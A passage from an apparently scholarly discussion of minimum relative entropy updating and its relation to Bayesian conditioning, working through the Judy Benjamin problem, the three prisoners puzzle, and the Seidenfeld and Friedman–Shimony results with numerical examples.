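In the second example, a man must open one of two doors, with a princess behind one and a tiger behind the other. He first thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either. If he expects to learn nothing more, he may as well choose at random, so his credence that he will open door 1 is 0.5 wherever the tiger is. Then he hears what sounds like growling behind door 1, and his credence that the tiger is there rises to 0.8. Jeffrey conditioning leaves his credence that he will open door 1 at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.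 But he is now very unlikely to open it, wherever the tiger is, because his choice depends on where he thinks the tiger is, not on where it actually is.

Hunter thought that defenders had a plausible answer to both examples, but he had no space to give it. One answer is that the person in each example learned more than the constraint expresses. Someone who learns the chance of heads learns something about the coin. If the space of possibilities includes the coin's chance, "the chance is 2/3" is an ordinary event, and conditioning on it gives heads a credence of 2/3 and the official coin a credence of zero. Similarly, the man at the doors has learned that he now suspects door 1, which bears on what he will do. Subset independence applies only when the information about the cells includes nothing about their contents, so neither example contradicts it.

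Hunter doubted the axiom because of these two examples, and he warned that defending it by appeal to maximum entropy would be circular. The answer above avoids this circularity because it doesn't mention entropy. But the answer makes the axiom less useful, because before applying it to a report one has to decide whether the report contains anything beyond its constraint, and the axiom doesn't help with that.

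### Private Benjamin

The best-known case of this kind comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who had presented the rule sympathetically a year earlier. *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen 1981) borrows its heroine from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin's patrol is lost during war games. Half of the area belongs to her own side, the Blue Army, and half to the Red Army, and each half has a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. She thinks all four quadrants are equally likely. An officer at her headquarters radios that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red Headquarters area. Then the radio fails. What should her credence in being in Blue territory be now?

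Most people answer that it should stay at 1/2, because the officer said nothing about Red versus Blue. Her credences would then be 3/8 in Red Headquarters, 1/8 in Red Second Company and 1/4 in each Blue quadrant. Van Fraassen later reported that seminar and conference audiences overwhelmingly gave this answer.

The rule gives a different one. Let x be the new credence in Blue. Inside Red, the credences must move from 1/2 and 1/2 to 3/4 and 1/4, and the relative entropy of this change is

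K = ¾ log(¾ ÷ ½) + ¼ log(¼ ÷ ½) = 0.131 nats.

The total to minimise is the cost of moving credence between Blue and Red plus the cost of the rearrangement inside Red:

x log(2x) + (1 − x) log(2(1 − x)) + K(1 − x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives log(x/(1 − x)) = K, so the odds of Blue to Red are exp(0.131) = 1.140 and x, the probability of Blue, is 0.533. The probability of Red Headquarters is 0.351 and that of Red Second Company is 0.117. Van Fraassen got the same figures from the odds 1 : 3 : 2 × 3^(3/4) for Red Second Company, Red Headquarters and Blue.

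The shift comes from the last term of the total. Each unit of credence in Red adds K, for the rearrangement there, while credence in Blue doesn't, so moving some credence to Blue lowers the total slightly. Keeping Blue at 1/2 would give a total of 0.065 nats, against 0.063 for the rule's answer.

Subset independence requires the credences conditional on Red to be 3/4 and 1/4 whatever the total for Red is, so it doesn't determine how far that total shifts. Someone who is sure that the message is irrelevant to Red versus Blue can add the constraint that Blue stays at 1/2, and the rule then gives the popular answer.

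### A shift one can foresee

Odds of 7 to 1 raise the probability of Blue to 0.578. Odds of 1 to 3, which favour the Second Company area, raise it to 0.533, the same as odds of 3 to 1. K is zero for odds of 1 to 1 and positive for all others, so any uneven odds make Blue more probable. Van Fraassen joked that the danger of being in the enemy's headquarters area seemed to make Judy indulge in "wishful thinking".

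She can also foresee the shift. Suppose she knows that the officer is about to give odds of 3 to 1 but doesn't know which way. She would now sell for 50p a ticket that pays £1 if she is in Blue territory. After either message, she would consider 53p a fair price for buying it back, so another soldier could take 3p from her without risk. If either message would raise her probability of being in Blue territory to 0.533, it should have been 0.533 already.

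Teddy Seidenfeld generalised the point in 1986, in his Result 4. Take any two propositions E and F, and suppose that someone's credence in E given F was c₀ and that new evidence requires it to be c. By the same calculation as Judy's, the rule multiplies the odds against F by exp(K), where

K = c log(c/c₀) + (1 − c) log((1 − c)/(1 − c₀)).

K is positive unless c equals c₀, so a report of the probability of E given F can lower the credence in F but never raise it. For instance, someone who thinks a die is fair has credence 1/3 in a six given that the face is high (four, five or six). If he is told that this figure should be 1/2, his credence in a low face would rise from 0.5 to 0.515.

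We can enlarge the space of possibilities so that receiving a particular report is an event. If conditioning on this event always agrees with the rule, the credence in F before the report must equal the average of the possible credences after it, each weighted by the probability of the report that leads to it. If no report can raise the credence in F, that average can equal the starting credence only if reports that lower it have probability zero. The person must therefore have been certain of being told c₀, the figure he already had. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern describe Seidenfeld's conditions as very weak and his result as a strengthening of a 1971 theorem by Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony.

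### The limiting case

The popular answer has a difficulty too, which the philosopher Peter Williams pointed out in time for van Fraassen to add a footnote. Suppose the officer says that if Judy is in Red territory, she is certainly in the Headquarters area. This seems to mean only that she is not in the Red Second Company area. Conditioning on that leaves three quadrants, two of them Blue, so Blue gets a credence of 2/3. The rule's answers approach 2/3 as the odds grow, but someone who stays at 1/2 for all finite odds has to jump to 2/3 at certainty. In later work, van Fraassen took this as a decisive argument against the popular answer and came to endorse minimum relative entropy updating as one of a family of acceptable rules.

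The argument supports a shift towards Blue, but not the exact credence the rule gives. Minimising Σ q(i)²/p(i), the rival rule that Csiszár excluded because it makes the order of learning matter, also reaches 2/3 in the limit. In a conference presentation, Douven and Romeijn (2009) objected that each rule based on a distance from the prior gives Judy a different credence, and that there are no principled grounds for choosing between them.

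| Odds of Headquarters to Second Company, if in Red | Least D(q,p): credence in Blue | Least Σ q²/p: credence in Blue | Least D(p,q): credence in Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.556 | 0.500 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.578 | 0.610 | 0.500 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.654 | 0.662 | 0.500 |
| Certainty | 0.667 | 0.667 | none |

The last column shows the result of minimising relative entropy with its arguments reversed. This rule keeps Blue at 1/2 for all finite odds, but it gives no answer at certainty. D(p,q) is infinite whenever q rules out something that p allowed, so the rule cannot be applied to any evidence that rules out a possibility.

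Douven and Romeijn nevertheless prefer the answer in that column. In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2009), they argue that Jeffrey conditioning solves the problem if one uses a suitable partition. With Blue, Red Headquarters and Red Second Company as cells, and new credences of 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8, Jeffrey's formula gives the popular answer. They then show that a distance function can underpin this choice. The 2011 version, published under the same title in *Mind*, adds distances that take account of how firmly a person holds each proposition. But Jeffrey conditioning needs the 1/2 as an input, and Douven and Romeijn supply it by listing "Blue does not change" among the requirements for a solution. Jon Williamson reportedly objected that this begs the question, and they replied that one cannot beg a question merely by recording an intuition.

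### Treating the message as an event

*Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern 2013, first appeared in 1997) derives the 1/2 rather than assuming it. Van Fraassen treats the officer's message as an instruction to Judy to make her credences fit the odds. As a statement about her credences, it would be false when she hears it, because she thinks the two Red areas are equally likely. Grove and Halpern instead treat it as a true report of the officer's own credences, which Judy can condition on if her space of possibilities includes what the officer might believe.

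Their space contains every way of distributing credence over the four quadrants, and before the message Judy thinks each is equally likely to be the officer's. They assume that the officer would have reported his odds within Red, whatever they were, and nothing else. They also assume that Judy trusts him, so her credence in a quadrant is the average of the credences he might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

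Under these assumptions, the officer's credence in Blue is independent of his odds within Red. Learning his odds therefore doesn't change her distribution for his credence in Blue, which still has density 6p(1 − p) and mean 1/2, so her own credence in Blue stays at 1/2 whatever the odds.

The answer stays at 1/2 even when the officer is sure of the Headquarters area, because of how Grove and Halpern interpret certainty. They suppose that he can state his odds only approximately, so "certainly Headquarters, if Red" means that Red Second Company has at most some tiny share ε of his credence in Red. If he thinks Judy is almost certainly in Blue, his credence in Red is itself tiny, and a share ε of it is a much stricter limit. "You are not in Red Second Company" would instead mean that his credence in this area is at most ε. This is easy to satisfy when he thinks Judy is almost certainly in Blue,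 so conditioning on it favours Blue and gives 2/3. The two conditions allow him almost the same credences in the Red Second Company area, but they lead to different answers.

Grove and Halpern acknowledge that the story does not settle their assumptions. They also note that "equally likely" depends on how one describes the officer's possible credences, since a uniform distribution over the squares of these probabilities would be quite different from one over the probabilities themselves. They conclude that Judy has to think about where the information came from, and that no mechanical rule can do this for her.

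### What the officer would have said otherwise

The mathematician Randall McCutcheon rejects both 0.533 and 1/2 in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*. He objects to the rule because the shift is foreseeable, and to Grove and Halpern because their picture of the officer is unrealistic. On their assumptions, the officer's credence in Blue is over 390 times as likely to lie between 0.267 and 0.268 as between 0 and 0.001. But officers sometimes find out where a patrol is, and then their credence in Blue is close to 0 or 1.

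He also argues that the popular answer contradicts itself in the limiting case. An officer who has ruled out only Red Second Company could report "if you are in Red, you are certainly in the Headquarters area". Another officer with the same information, but in the habit of comparing different areas, could report "if you are not in Red Headquarters, you are certainly in Blue". If the first report leaves Blue at 1/2 because it seems irrelevant to the choice between Red and Blue, the second should leave Red Headquarters at 1/4 for the same reason, which would put Blue at 3/4. But the two officers would send their reports in exactly the same circumstances, so Judy's credence in Blue cannot depend on which report she receives.

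A small model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that the officer has managed to rule out exactly one of three regions: Blue, Red Headquarters or Red Second Company. His message shows that it was Red Second Company. If Judy is in Blue, he must have ruled out one of the two Red areas, and each is equally likely. If she is in Red Headquarters, he ruled out either Blue or Red Second Company. If these were equally likely too, Judy's credence in Blue should be

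(0.5 × 0.5)/(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 2/3,

as the limiting argument says. But Blue is twice as large as either Red area, and a large region may be harder to rule out. If an officer who could rule out either one would rule out Red Second Company two times in three, the 0.5 in the last term becomes 2/3 and Blue gets 0.6.

McCutcheon calls this effect regression to the mean. When evidence from an unknown source rules out all but two regions, the credences in those regions should end up closer together than conditioning alone would make them. He places the limiting answer between 1/2 and 2/3, and doubts that anyone will find an exact figure.

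The officer opens by saying he doesn't know whether Judy has strayed into Red territory, which tells her that he has not ruled out Blue. If she had given a credence of 0.1 to his having ruled it out, those words alone should raise her credence in Blue from 0.5 to 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. This rise is larger than the one the rule produces, and it does not depend on the 3 to 1 odds.

### When the simple update is safe

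Grünwald and Halpern study the general question of when it is safe to ignore how a message came about. They compare a "naive" space, which contains only the possible states of the world, with a "sophisticated" space, which also includes what the informant would say in each state. They count updating in the naive space as legitimate when it agrees with conditioning in the sophisticated one.

Their main illustration is an old puzzle about three prisoners, a, b and c. Two of them will be executed, and a thinks each of the three is equally likely to be spared. He asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer says "b". Conditioning on "b will be executed" raises a's credence that he will be spared from 1/3 to 1/2. If the jailer had said "c", the same calculation would have given 1/2. So, like Judy, the prisoner could have foreseen the rise before asking.

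The naive space leaves out how the jailer chooses. If a will be spared, both b and c will die, and the jailer may name either. Let s be the probability that he then names b. After hearing "b", a's credence that he will be spared should be s/(1 + s). If the jailer picks at random, this is 1/3, and a has learned nothing about his own fate. It equals the naive answer, 1/2, only if s is 1, meaning that the jailer names b whenever he can. But then hearing "c" would mean that a was certain to die. So the naive answer cannot be right for both replies, however the jailer chooses.

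Statisticians call the condition that fails here coarsening at random. An observation is coarse if it reveals only a set of possibilities that contains the truth. The coarsening is "at random" if the probability of getting that observation is the same for every possibility in the set. In the prisoners' case, the jailer is certain to say "b" if c will be spared but says it only with probability s if a will be. The condition can hold in practice. In a drug trial, some patients drop out before anyone measures their blood pressure. Researchers can ignore the missing results if the drop-outs were no more likely than the others to have had a good or bad result, but not if the drug made them ill.

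Jeffrey conditioning requires the observation to be equally probable for all the possibilities within each cell. This condition also explains Hunter's two examples, both of which violate it. If the coin lands heads, a report that its chance of heads is 2/3 is much more likely for a trick coin than for an official one. If the tiger is behind door 1, a man who suspects it is there is much less likely to open that door. For the dimly lit die, Jeffrey conditioning is right as long as the glimpse would have been equally likely for a two, a four and a six.

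Grünwald and Halpern prove a harsher result about constraints that Jeffrey conditioning cannot handle. They consider evidence that fixes the credences of two overlapping events, when only two reports are possible. Suppose that all four results of tossing two coins have prior credence 1/4, and that the report will be either "heads has credence 0.7 for each coin" or "heads has credence 0.3 for each coin", with equal probability. For two heads, the rule gives 0.49 after the first report and 0.09 after the second. These average 0.29, whereas conditioning would keep the average at the prior of 0.25, so the rule disagrees with conditioning after at least one of the reports. Each report raises or lowers the credence in heads for both coins, so a person who expected one of them should not have thought the coins independent.

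This theorem covers only two possible reports, which limits its force. If the reports "0.7 and 0.3" and "0.3 and 0.7" were also possible, and all four were equally likely, the rule's credences in two heads would be 0.49, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09, which average 0.25, and the rule would agree with conditioning every time. Seidenfeld's result is more damaging because it holds for any collection of reports about the credence in E given F. Grünwald and Halpern make one exception, for constraints that come from the average of a long run of trials, where the counting theorems apply.

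### Defences of the entropy answer

Some philosophers think 0.533 is right. Lukits (2014), in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, argues that an intuitive approach to the problem supports the rule, and that its opponents assume independence without justification. Grove and Halpern's derivation depends on independence between the officer's odds and his credence in Blue. But they derived this independence from a uniform distribution over his possible credences, so anyone who rejects their derivation has to object to the distribution, as McCutcheon does.

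Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, interprets Judy as exercising "epistemic charity" towards the officer, by assuming that his report leaves out nothing relevant, rather than trying to be as uncertain as possible. The answer of 0.533 then depends on what Judy believes about her informant, which Grove and Halpern also wanted her to consider. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, responded with his own example, which supports the reversed relative entropy and so the popular answer. McCutcheon also found problems in the page proofs of another attempt to justify the rule's answer, by Eva, Hartmann and Rad, but acknowledges in *Eva, Hartmann and Rad on Kullback-Leibler Minimization* (2019) that the three have since fixed these.

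The counting argument gives a case where 0.533 is correct. Suppose there are a very large number of patrols, each equally likely to be in any quadrant, and Judy learns that exactly three quarters of those in Red territory are in the Headquarters area. That uneven split is less surprising if fewer patrols are in Red, so she should conclude that about 53.3 per cent of all the patrols are in Blue. If she knows nothing that distinguishes her patrol from the rest, 0.533 is also her credence that she is in Blue. Skyrms based a general defence of the rule on extended spaces of this kind. Judy's conclusion is consistent with Seidenfeld's result, because before learning the split she would have been almost certain that it was even. But her officer is giving his opinion about one patrol, and she had no reason to be almost certain that his odds would be even.

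In other cases 1/2 is plainly correct. Suppose that a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and that a lamp connected to it shows either red or green when the switch is on. Someone who thought the two colours equally likely learns from the manufacturer that the lamp shows red three times out of four. The numbers are the same as Judy's, with "off" in place of Blue, and the rule raises the credence that the switch is off to 0.533. But how the lamp works is no evidence about whether anybody has turned it on. Grünwald and Halpern cite Hunter's *Causality and maximum entropy updating* (1989), along with van Fraassen's article, as a source of cases where the rule gives counterintuitive results. One proposed remedy is to maximise entropy in causal order, first for the cause and then for the effect given the cause. This keeps the credence that the switch is off at 1/2, but it requires knowing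 which is the cause, and the constraint doesn't specify that.

### The rule or the constraint

The same constraint, odds of 3 to 1 within a cell that began with credence 1/2, therefore fits several stories in which different credences are right. The right credence is 1/2 in the switch story and 0.533 in the typical patrol story, while in Judy's case it depends on what else the officer might have said. A rule that takes only the prior over the quadrants and the constraint as inputs can't be right in all these cases, because those inputs are the same in each. This is also true of rules that use the reversed relative entropy or any other distance. In this sense, the mistake is turning the message into a constraint.

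However, the reply that Judy should have included everything relevant does not fully defend minimum relative entropy updating. Much of the rule's appeal is that it gives an answer when the evidence comes only as a constraint, and its defenders often present this as its advantage over conditioning. The reply amounts to advising Judy to build the larger space and condition in it, and once she has done that, she no longer needs the rule. If she can't, the rule still gives her 0.533, and Seidenfeld's result shows that this figure could agree with conditioning on the officer's message only if she had been certain of hearing even odds.

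That leaves the rule with only the case in which someone accepts a constraint with no idea how it arose. Hunter's version of the loaded die looks like such a case, because it leaves out who worked out the mean of 4.5, how they did it, and what other figures they might have reported.

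## Whether the rule agrees with Bayesian conditioning

Judy Benjamin could treat her officer's message as a constraint or as an event, and the two treatments led to different credences. Defenders of minimum relative entropy updating still hold that Bayesian updating is a special case of it. Caticha and Giffin concluded this in 2006 and called the two "completely compatible". The special-case claim is a theorem with a short proof. Complete compatibility is harder to defend, because a new observation can conflict with a constraint that someone already holds, and because one can have credences in advance about learning a constraint.

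### When the evidence is an event

Suppose the evidence is that an event E occurred. The candidates are then the distributions q that give E a credence of 1, and the formula that splits relative entropy into a part inside the cells and a part between them becomes

D(q,p) = Σ q(i) log(q(i)/p(i given E)) − log p(E).

Suppose we learn that event E has occurred, and the rule picks the distribution q that minimizes relative entropy from the prior p among those that give E probability 1. The relative entropy of each candidate is Σ q(i) log[q(i) / p(i given E)] − log p(E). The last term is the same for every candidate, and the sum is never negative and is zero only when q(i) equals p(i given E), so the rule agrees with conditioning. For a fair die that has landed on an odd number, it gives 1, 3 and 5 a credence of 1/3 each, and the relative entropy is −log ½ = 0.693 nats.

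Applying the same proof to pairs of a hypothesis and an observation gives Bayes' theorem for hypotheses. Caticha stresses that neither is known before an experiment, so the prior has to cover both together. Suppose a drawer contains a fair coin and a coin with a 0.75 chance of heads, and someone picks one at random and tosses it. "Fair coin, heads" has a credence of 0.25 and "biased coin, heads" has 0.375. If the coin lands heads, the rule removes the two pairs with tails and keeps the other two in the same proportion. The credence that the coin is fair becomes 0.25/0.625 = 0.4, as Bayes' theorem requires. Caticha credits the philosopher Peter Williams with an earlier derivation of this result and thinks that derivation has had too little recognition.

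### Constraints that an observation upsets

Suppose someone keeps the constraints he already satisfies and adds the information that E occurred. According to Result 1 in Seidenfeld's 1986 paper, the rule agrees with conditioning provided that the conditional credences still satisfy the old constraints. The conditional distribution has the lowest relative entropy of all those that give E a credence of 1, so if it meets the old constraints, it also has the lowest relative entropy of those that meet them. Conditioning always preserves constraints of the form "A occurred", because a credence of 1 stays at 1, but it usually violates constraints on expected values.

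For example, someone who thinks a die is fair assigns the roll an expected value of 3.5. He then learns that the roll was odd. Conditioning gives 1/3 each to 1, 3 and 5, whose mean is 3. If he also requires the mean to stay at 3.5, the rule gives them probabilities of 0.216, 0.318 and 0.466.

The order of learning can matter too. Someone can learn first that the loaded die has a mean of 4.5 and then that the roll was odd, or the reverse, imposing only the latest piece of information at each step.

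| What the person does | Credences in 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|
| Learns the mean, then that the roll was odd | 0.133, 0.280, 0.587 |
| Learns that the roll was odd, then the mean | 0.038, 0.174, 0.788 |
| Imposes both at once | 0.038, 0.174, 0.788 |

This does not contradict the transitivity Csiszár proved for relative entropy, which concerns learning part of the evidence and then all of it. In the first row, the person drops the constraint on the mean when he learns that the roll was odd, and his expected value falls to 3.91. In the second row, he cannot drop the information that the roll was odd, because the rule never restores credence to a face that has none.

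Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, treat this as a question of which constraints still hold. One should impose the old and new constraints together if the old one is still valid, but update in sequence and drop the old one if the new information makes it obsolete. An expected value of 3.5 described the person's credences before he knew anything about the roll, so an odd result makes it obsolete, and the right answer is 1/3 for each odd number. Someone who expects 4.5 and then sees a one has to drop the old constraint, because no distribution satisfies both.

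For an unknown quantity θ, such as a coin's chance of heads, both procedures lead to the same formula:

new P(θ) ∝ old P(θ) · P(data given θ) · exp(βf(θ)),

where the constraint fixes the expected value of f(θ). The procedures differ in how they set β. In sequence, one chooses β before seeing the data, so that the prior satisfies the constraint, and the data may then move the expected value. Together, one chooses β after seeing the data, so that the posterior satisfies it.

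Giffin's thesis illustrates the choice with a factory that makes loaded dice. The loading varies, but on average a two is twice as likely as a five. A customer who buys one die and tosses it many times should update on the average first and then on the tosses, because the factory's average is only a starting point for judging this die. An engineer studying the whole production, who tosses many dice once each, should impose the average and the data together.

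Imposing a constraint and then conditioning on data can give a very different result from imposing the constraint and the data together. Suppose a factory's coins have a chance of heads of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and the prior treats the three as equally likely. Learning that the average chance is 0.6 changes these credences to 0.154, 0.292 and 0.554. A customer's coin then lands heads twice in ten tosses. If the customer conditions on the tosses, his credences become 0.769, 0.228 and 0.004, and his expected chance of heads falls to 0.31. If he also requires the expected chance to stay at 0.6, his credences become 0.036, 0.528 and 0.436, and the expected chance remains 0.6 however many tails he sees.

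The customer's case is convincing, but it is ordinary Bayesian updating with MaxEnt supplying the prior. The method is meant to go further in the engineer's case, which is less clear. If θ describes the production as a whole, "a two is twice as likely as a five" is a fact about θ, and the engineer could condition on it by discarding every θ for which it is false. If he instead requires only that the expected values have this ratio, he can keep some credence in values of θ that contradict what he has been told.

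Giffin and Caticha's advice removes the conflict over the odd roll, but it leaves much of the reasoning outside the rule, because the formula doesn't determine whether a constraint has lapsed. In the customer's case, we recognise the right decision largely because the alternative would stop him learning about his coin, which is a Bayesian reason.

### The theorem of Friedman and Shimony

So far the event has been a fact about the roll. In 1971 the philosophers Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony considered what follows if learning the constraint is itself an event, and if conditioning on it agrees with MaxEnt. Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, works through their proof for a six-sided die. In outline:

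1. Before any evidence, each face has a credence of 1/6.
2. Extend the space so that "one learns that the mean is r" is an event, for every r between 1 and 6. Exactly one of these events will happen, and the person has some distribution of credence over them.
3. Suppose that conditioning on any of them gives the MaxEnt credences, exp(λi)/Z, where λ is the multiplier for that r. It is zero when r is 3.5.
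4. By the law of total probability, the credence in each face must equal the weighted average of its possible later values, as Judy's credence in Blue had to. So for each face i, the average of exp(λi)/Z over the possible values of λ must be 1/6.
5. Treat this average as a function of i, and let i be any number, not only a whole one. The graph of exp(λi) curves upwards unless λ is zero, and an average of such curves also curves upwards. The function is therefore strictly convex unless λ is certain to be zero.
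6. A strictly convex function can take the same value at no more than two points, but this one equals 1/6 at six. So λ is certain to be zero.

The person must therefore have had probability 1 that the mean he was about to learn was 3.5.

Suppose someone gives each face of a die probability 1/6 and expects to hear either "the mean is 2.5" or "the mean is 4.5", with equal probability. The average of the two MaxEnt distributions he would adopt is 0.201, 0.159, 0.140, 0.140, 0.159 and 0.201 for faces one to six. His current probabilities should match this average, so he should already believe that a one or a six is more likely than a three or a four, but he considers all the faces equally likely.

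Friedman and Shimony had in mind a physical system with several energy states, where λ corresponds to temperature. *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* (Friedman 1973) concludes that someone who knows only the energy states must be certain that the system's surroundings are infinitely hot. The 1971 proof assumed that one of the energies equals the average of them all, which is not true of a die's faces. *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (Shimony 1973) removed this assumption and proved the result for any three or more distinct values. The difficulty does not arise with two values. A coin's mean completely determines its credences, and reports of 0.3 and 0.7 average to 0.5.

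Friedman also gives a simpler way to see the problem. Whatever mean one learns, MaxEnt never raises the credence in the middle energy state and nearly always lowers it. For the die, the credence in "three or four" is

1/(1 + x² + 1/x²),

where x = exp(λ). This is 1/3 when the mean is 3.5 and lower for every other mean: 0.280 for 4.5 and 0.208 for 5. As with Judy's credence in Red, reports can lower this credence but never raise it, so it was too high to begin with unless the person was certain of hearing 3.5.

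The theorem applies to a policy of following MaxEnt whatever mean one hears, but a single update can still agree with conditioning. Suppose an informant reports a mean of 4.5 with probability 0.5 if the next roll will be a six, and that this probability is divided by 1.449 for each spot fewer, so that it is 0.345 for a five. The informant might know something about how the die is loaded. Conditioning on the report then gives exactly the MaxEnt credences. But conditioning on the absence of a report gives credence 0.202 to a one and 0.110 to a six, whereas the MaxEnt user, who has heard no constraint, still assigns 1/6 to each face.

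### No exchangeable prior for the next roll

Jaynes set the expected value of the next roll equal to the average of the past ones. Result 3 of Seidenfeld's paper is that no exchangeable prior reproduces the credences Jaynes obtained this way.

If Jaynes's procedure is applied to runs of any length, two rolls are enough to show that it conflicts with conditioning an exchangeable prior. If the first roll is a six, the average is 6, so another six is certain and the sequence "six, three" has credence zero. If the first roll is a three, MaxEnt with a mean of 3 gives a six a credence of 0.103, so "three, six" has a positive credence if a three was possible on the first roll. An exchangeable prior must give the two sequences the same credence, because they differ only in order.

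A defender can reply that Jaynes's procedure is meant only for long runs. Friedman and Shimony's argument then applies. After a very long run, a person with an exchangeable prior knows the die's long-run average r, and his credences for the next roll should be the MaxEnt ones for r. The average of these credences over the values of r he thought possible must equal the 1/6 he gave each face at the start. He must therefore have been certain that r was 3.5, and he will still expect 3.5 on the next roll even if the last thousand have averaged 4.5.

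This also explains why the priors that come closest to MaxEnt are peculiar. With L = 1,000, the prior proportional to exp(L·H) assigns a probability of about 0.95 to the long-run average lying between 3.39 and 3.61, and this interval shrinks toward zero width as L grows. Someone who instead treats the average as a sufficient statistic, but is unsure of its value, must initially give a higher probability to a one or a six than to a three or a four.

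### Is this ignorance?

Several physicists and engineers answered the theorem within two years. Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, found no inconsistency. They inferred that "the die's mean is 3.5" and "there is no reason to prefer any face" have the same meaning, because MaxEnt gives the same distribution for both. Friedman replied that this inference assumes the validity of the method in dispute. Evidence that a die's mean is exactly 3.5 is different from having no evidence about the die.

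Gage and Hestenes argued that a uniform prior already implies an expected value of 3.5, so being certain of it is harmless. Friedman agreed that a person with this prior can be certain that his present expected value is 3.5. But because the prior is tentative, Friedman argued, the person should not be certain that his expected value will be the same after he has learned more. Similarly, a person can think today that rain tomorrow has a probability of 0.5 without being sure that he will still think so after seeing the forecast.

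Vaguer evidence does not help either. Friedman considers a report that the mean lies in some interval. MaxEnt then uses the point in the interval nearest to 3.5, so the person must be certain in advance that the interval will contain 3.5.

In his 1972 reply, Arthur Hobson accepted the theorem's conclusion and defended it as reasonable. He proved that a long-run average of 3.5 has probability 1 in a wide class of cases in which the data do not link one trial to another. He then argued that such a prediction carries little commitment, because inductive predictions are "only the best predictions possible on the basis of the given data" and may be wrong even when they have probability 1. If someone later learns that the die is weighted, that is information the original data lacked.

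Shimony tested this on Hobson's own example, a die known only to be a cube with one to six spots on its sides. If the die's centre of mass is noticeably nearer to one side, the opposite face will tend to come up, as Hobson accepted. Nearly every position of the centre of mass would make the long-run average differ at least slightly from 3.5. Being certain of 3.5 therefore means giving probability zero to nearly all positions inside the die. Shimony saw no reason to do this, least of all in a theory that requires people to acknowledge their ignorance.

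He also questioned whether the trials are independent. Successive tosses use the same die, so anything that affects one affects the others. Even if the data contain nothing about how the trials are related, treating them as certainly independent goes beyond the data. Shimony added that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied a way of assigning probabilities that makes trials independent, and had rejected it as a tool for inductive reasoning.

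This seems decisive against Hobson's claim that the certainty is harmless. Two people can both have credence 1/6 in each face, one because she has tested the die thoroughly and found it fair, the other because she has never seen it. Only the first has any reason to be certain about the long-run average.

### Two kinds of ignorance

In his 2012 paper on paradoxes, Caticha uses a similar distinction to defend the method. He describes two attempts to represent complete ignorance about a three-sided die with faces of one, two and three spots. The first maximises entropy without any constraint, which gives each face a credence of 1/3. The second supposes that the mean has some unknown value r, finds the MaxEnt distribution for each r, and averages over r. If every r between 1 and 3 is equally likely, the average gives a credence of 0.236 to a two and 0.382 to each of the other faces.

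Caticha argues that the second person is not completely ignorant, because that person treats the number of spots as the relevant quantity. If the faces were renumbered, so that one became two, two became three and three became one, the same procedure would count against a different face. A person who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer either numbering. The reply is persuasive for physics. Someone who knows that a gas is in thermal equilibrium should average over its possible temperatures, while someone who knows nothing about the gas does not even know that it has a temperature. The two should hold different credences, so nothing forces the temperature to be infinite.

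The reply works less well when a person is waiting to hear a mean. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the three-sided die learns that a friend is about to report its mean number of spots. He plans to apply MaxEnt to the reported figure. If he thinks all figures equally likely, his credence in a two should fall from 0.333 to 0.236 before he hears the figure. Caticha can accept this by treating the choice of quantity as information. But few users of MaxEnt would change their credences on learning what kind of figure was coming, and at that point they have no constraint to which they could apply the rule.

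### A space of long sequences

Brian Skyrms offered a more constructive answer in 1985, in a paper that presents maximum entropy inference as a special case of conditioning. Yu illustrates it with a die that has a mean of 5. The extended space contains every sequence of N rolls, all equally likely. "The mean is 5" becomes the event that the average of the sequence lies within some small distance ε of 5. One conditions on this event, lets N grow without limit, and then shrinks ε to zero. By the conditional limit theorem, the credences for a roll in the sequence approach

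0.02053, 0.03854, 0.07232, 0.13574, 0.25475, 0.47812,

which are the MaxEnt credences for a mean of 5. So conditioning and MaxEnt agree here without any appeal to entropy.

Friedman and Shimony's theorem still applies in this space, where equal probability for all sequences amounts to certainty that the die is fair. Nearly all long sequences therefore average close to 3.5, by the law of large numbers. Even for 100 rolls, the probability of an average of 5 or more is below one in 10¹⁸.

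Because of this certainty, a person with these credences learns nothing about the next roll from earlier ones, like Jaynes's poorly informed robot with its coin. Friedman had made the same objection to independent trials in 1973, arguing that if a long run strongly favours some outcomes, later trials will very likely favour them too. Skyrms's method can therefore handle a report about the whole sequence that includes the roll in question, but not the earlier rolls from which people normally infer that a die is loaded.

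In the space of infinite sequences of rolls, the event "the long-run average is 5" has probability zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability would divide by zero. One has to approach the event through a series of events with positive probability, and different series can give different answers. For example, leaving out the first roll doesn't change the average of an infinite sequence, so one could approach the same event by conditioning on the average of rolls 2 to N + 1. The first roll is independent of these rolls, so the credence in each of its outcomes remains 1/6 for every N and in the limit.

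A six thus gets probability 0.478 if the roll in question is a past roll included in the finite averages, and 0.167 if it is a further roll. Skyrms's construction requires the first reading, which the constraint "the mean is 5" does not specify.

### Harmless, or a problem for everyone

Yu defends Skyrms by arguing that Friedman and Shimony's result is either harmless or a problem for every way of extending the space. The first half of the argument is that an event in an infinite space can have probability zero without being impossible. So someone who gives probability 1 to an average near 3.5 does not rule out other averages, and if he learns that the mean is 5, he can still turn to the sequences with that mean.

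This answers the charge that he has closed his mind, but his opinions about the die are as strange as before. Over a million rolls, his odds that the average lies within 0.01 of 3.5 are more than a hundred million to one, so he should think it a good bet to stake a million pounds to win a penny that it does. It would be odd to call someone ignorant about an unfamiliar die if he would accept this bet on it.

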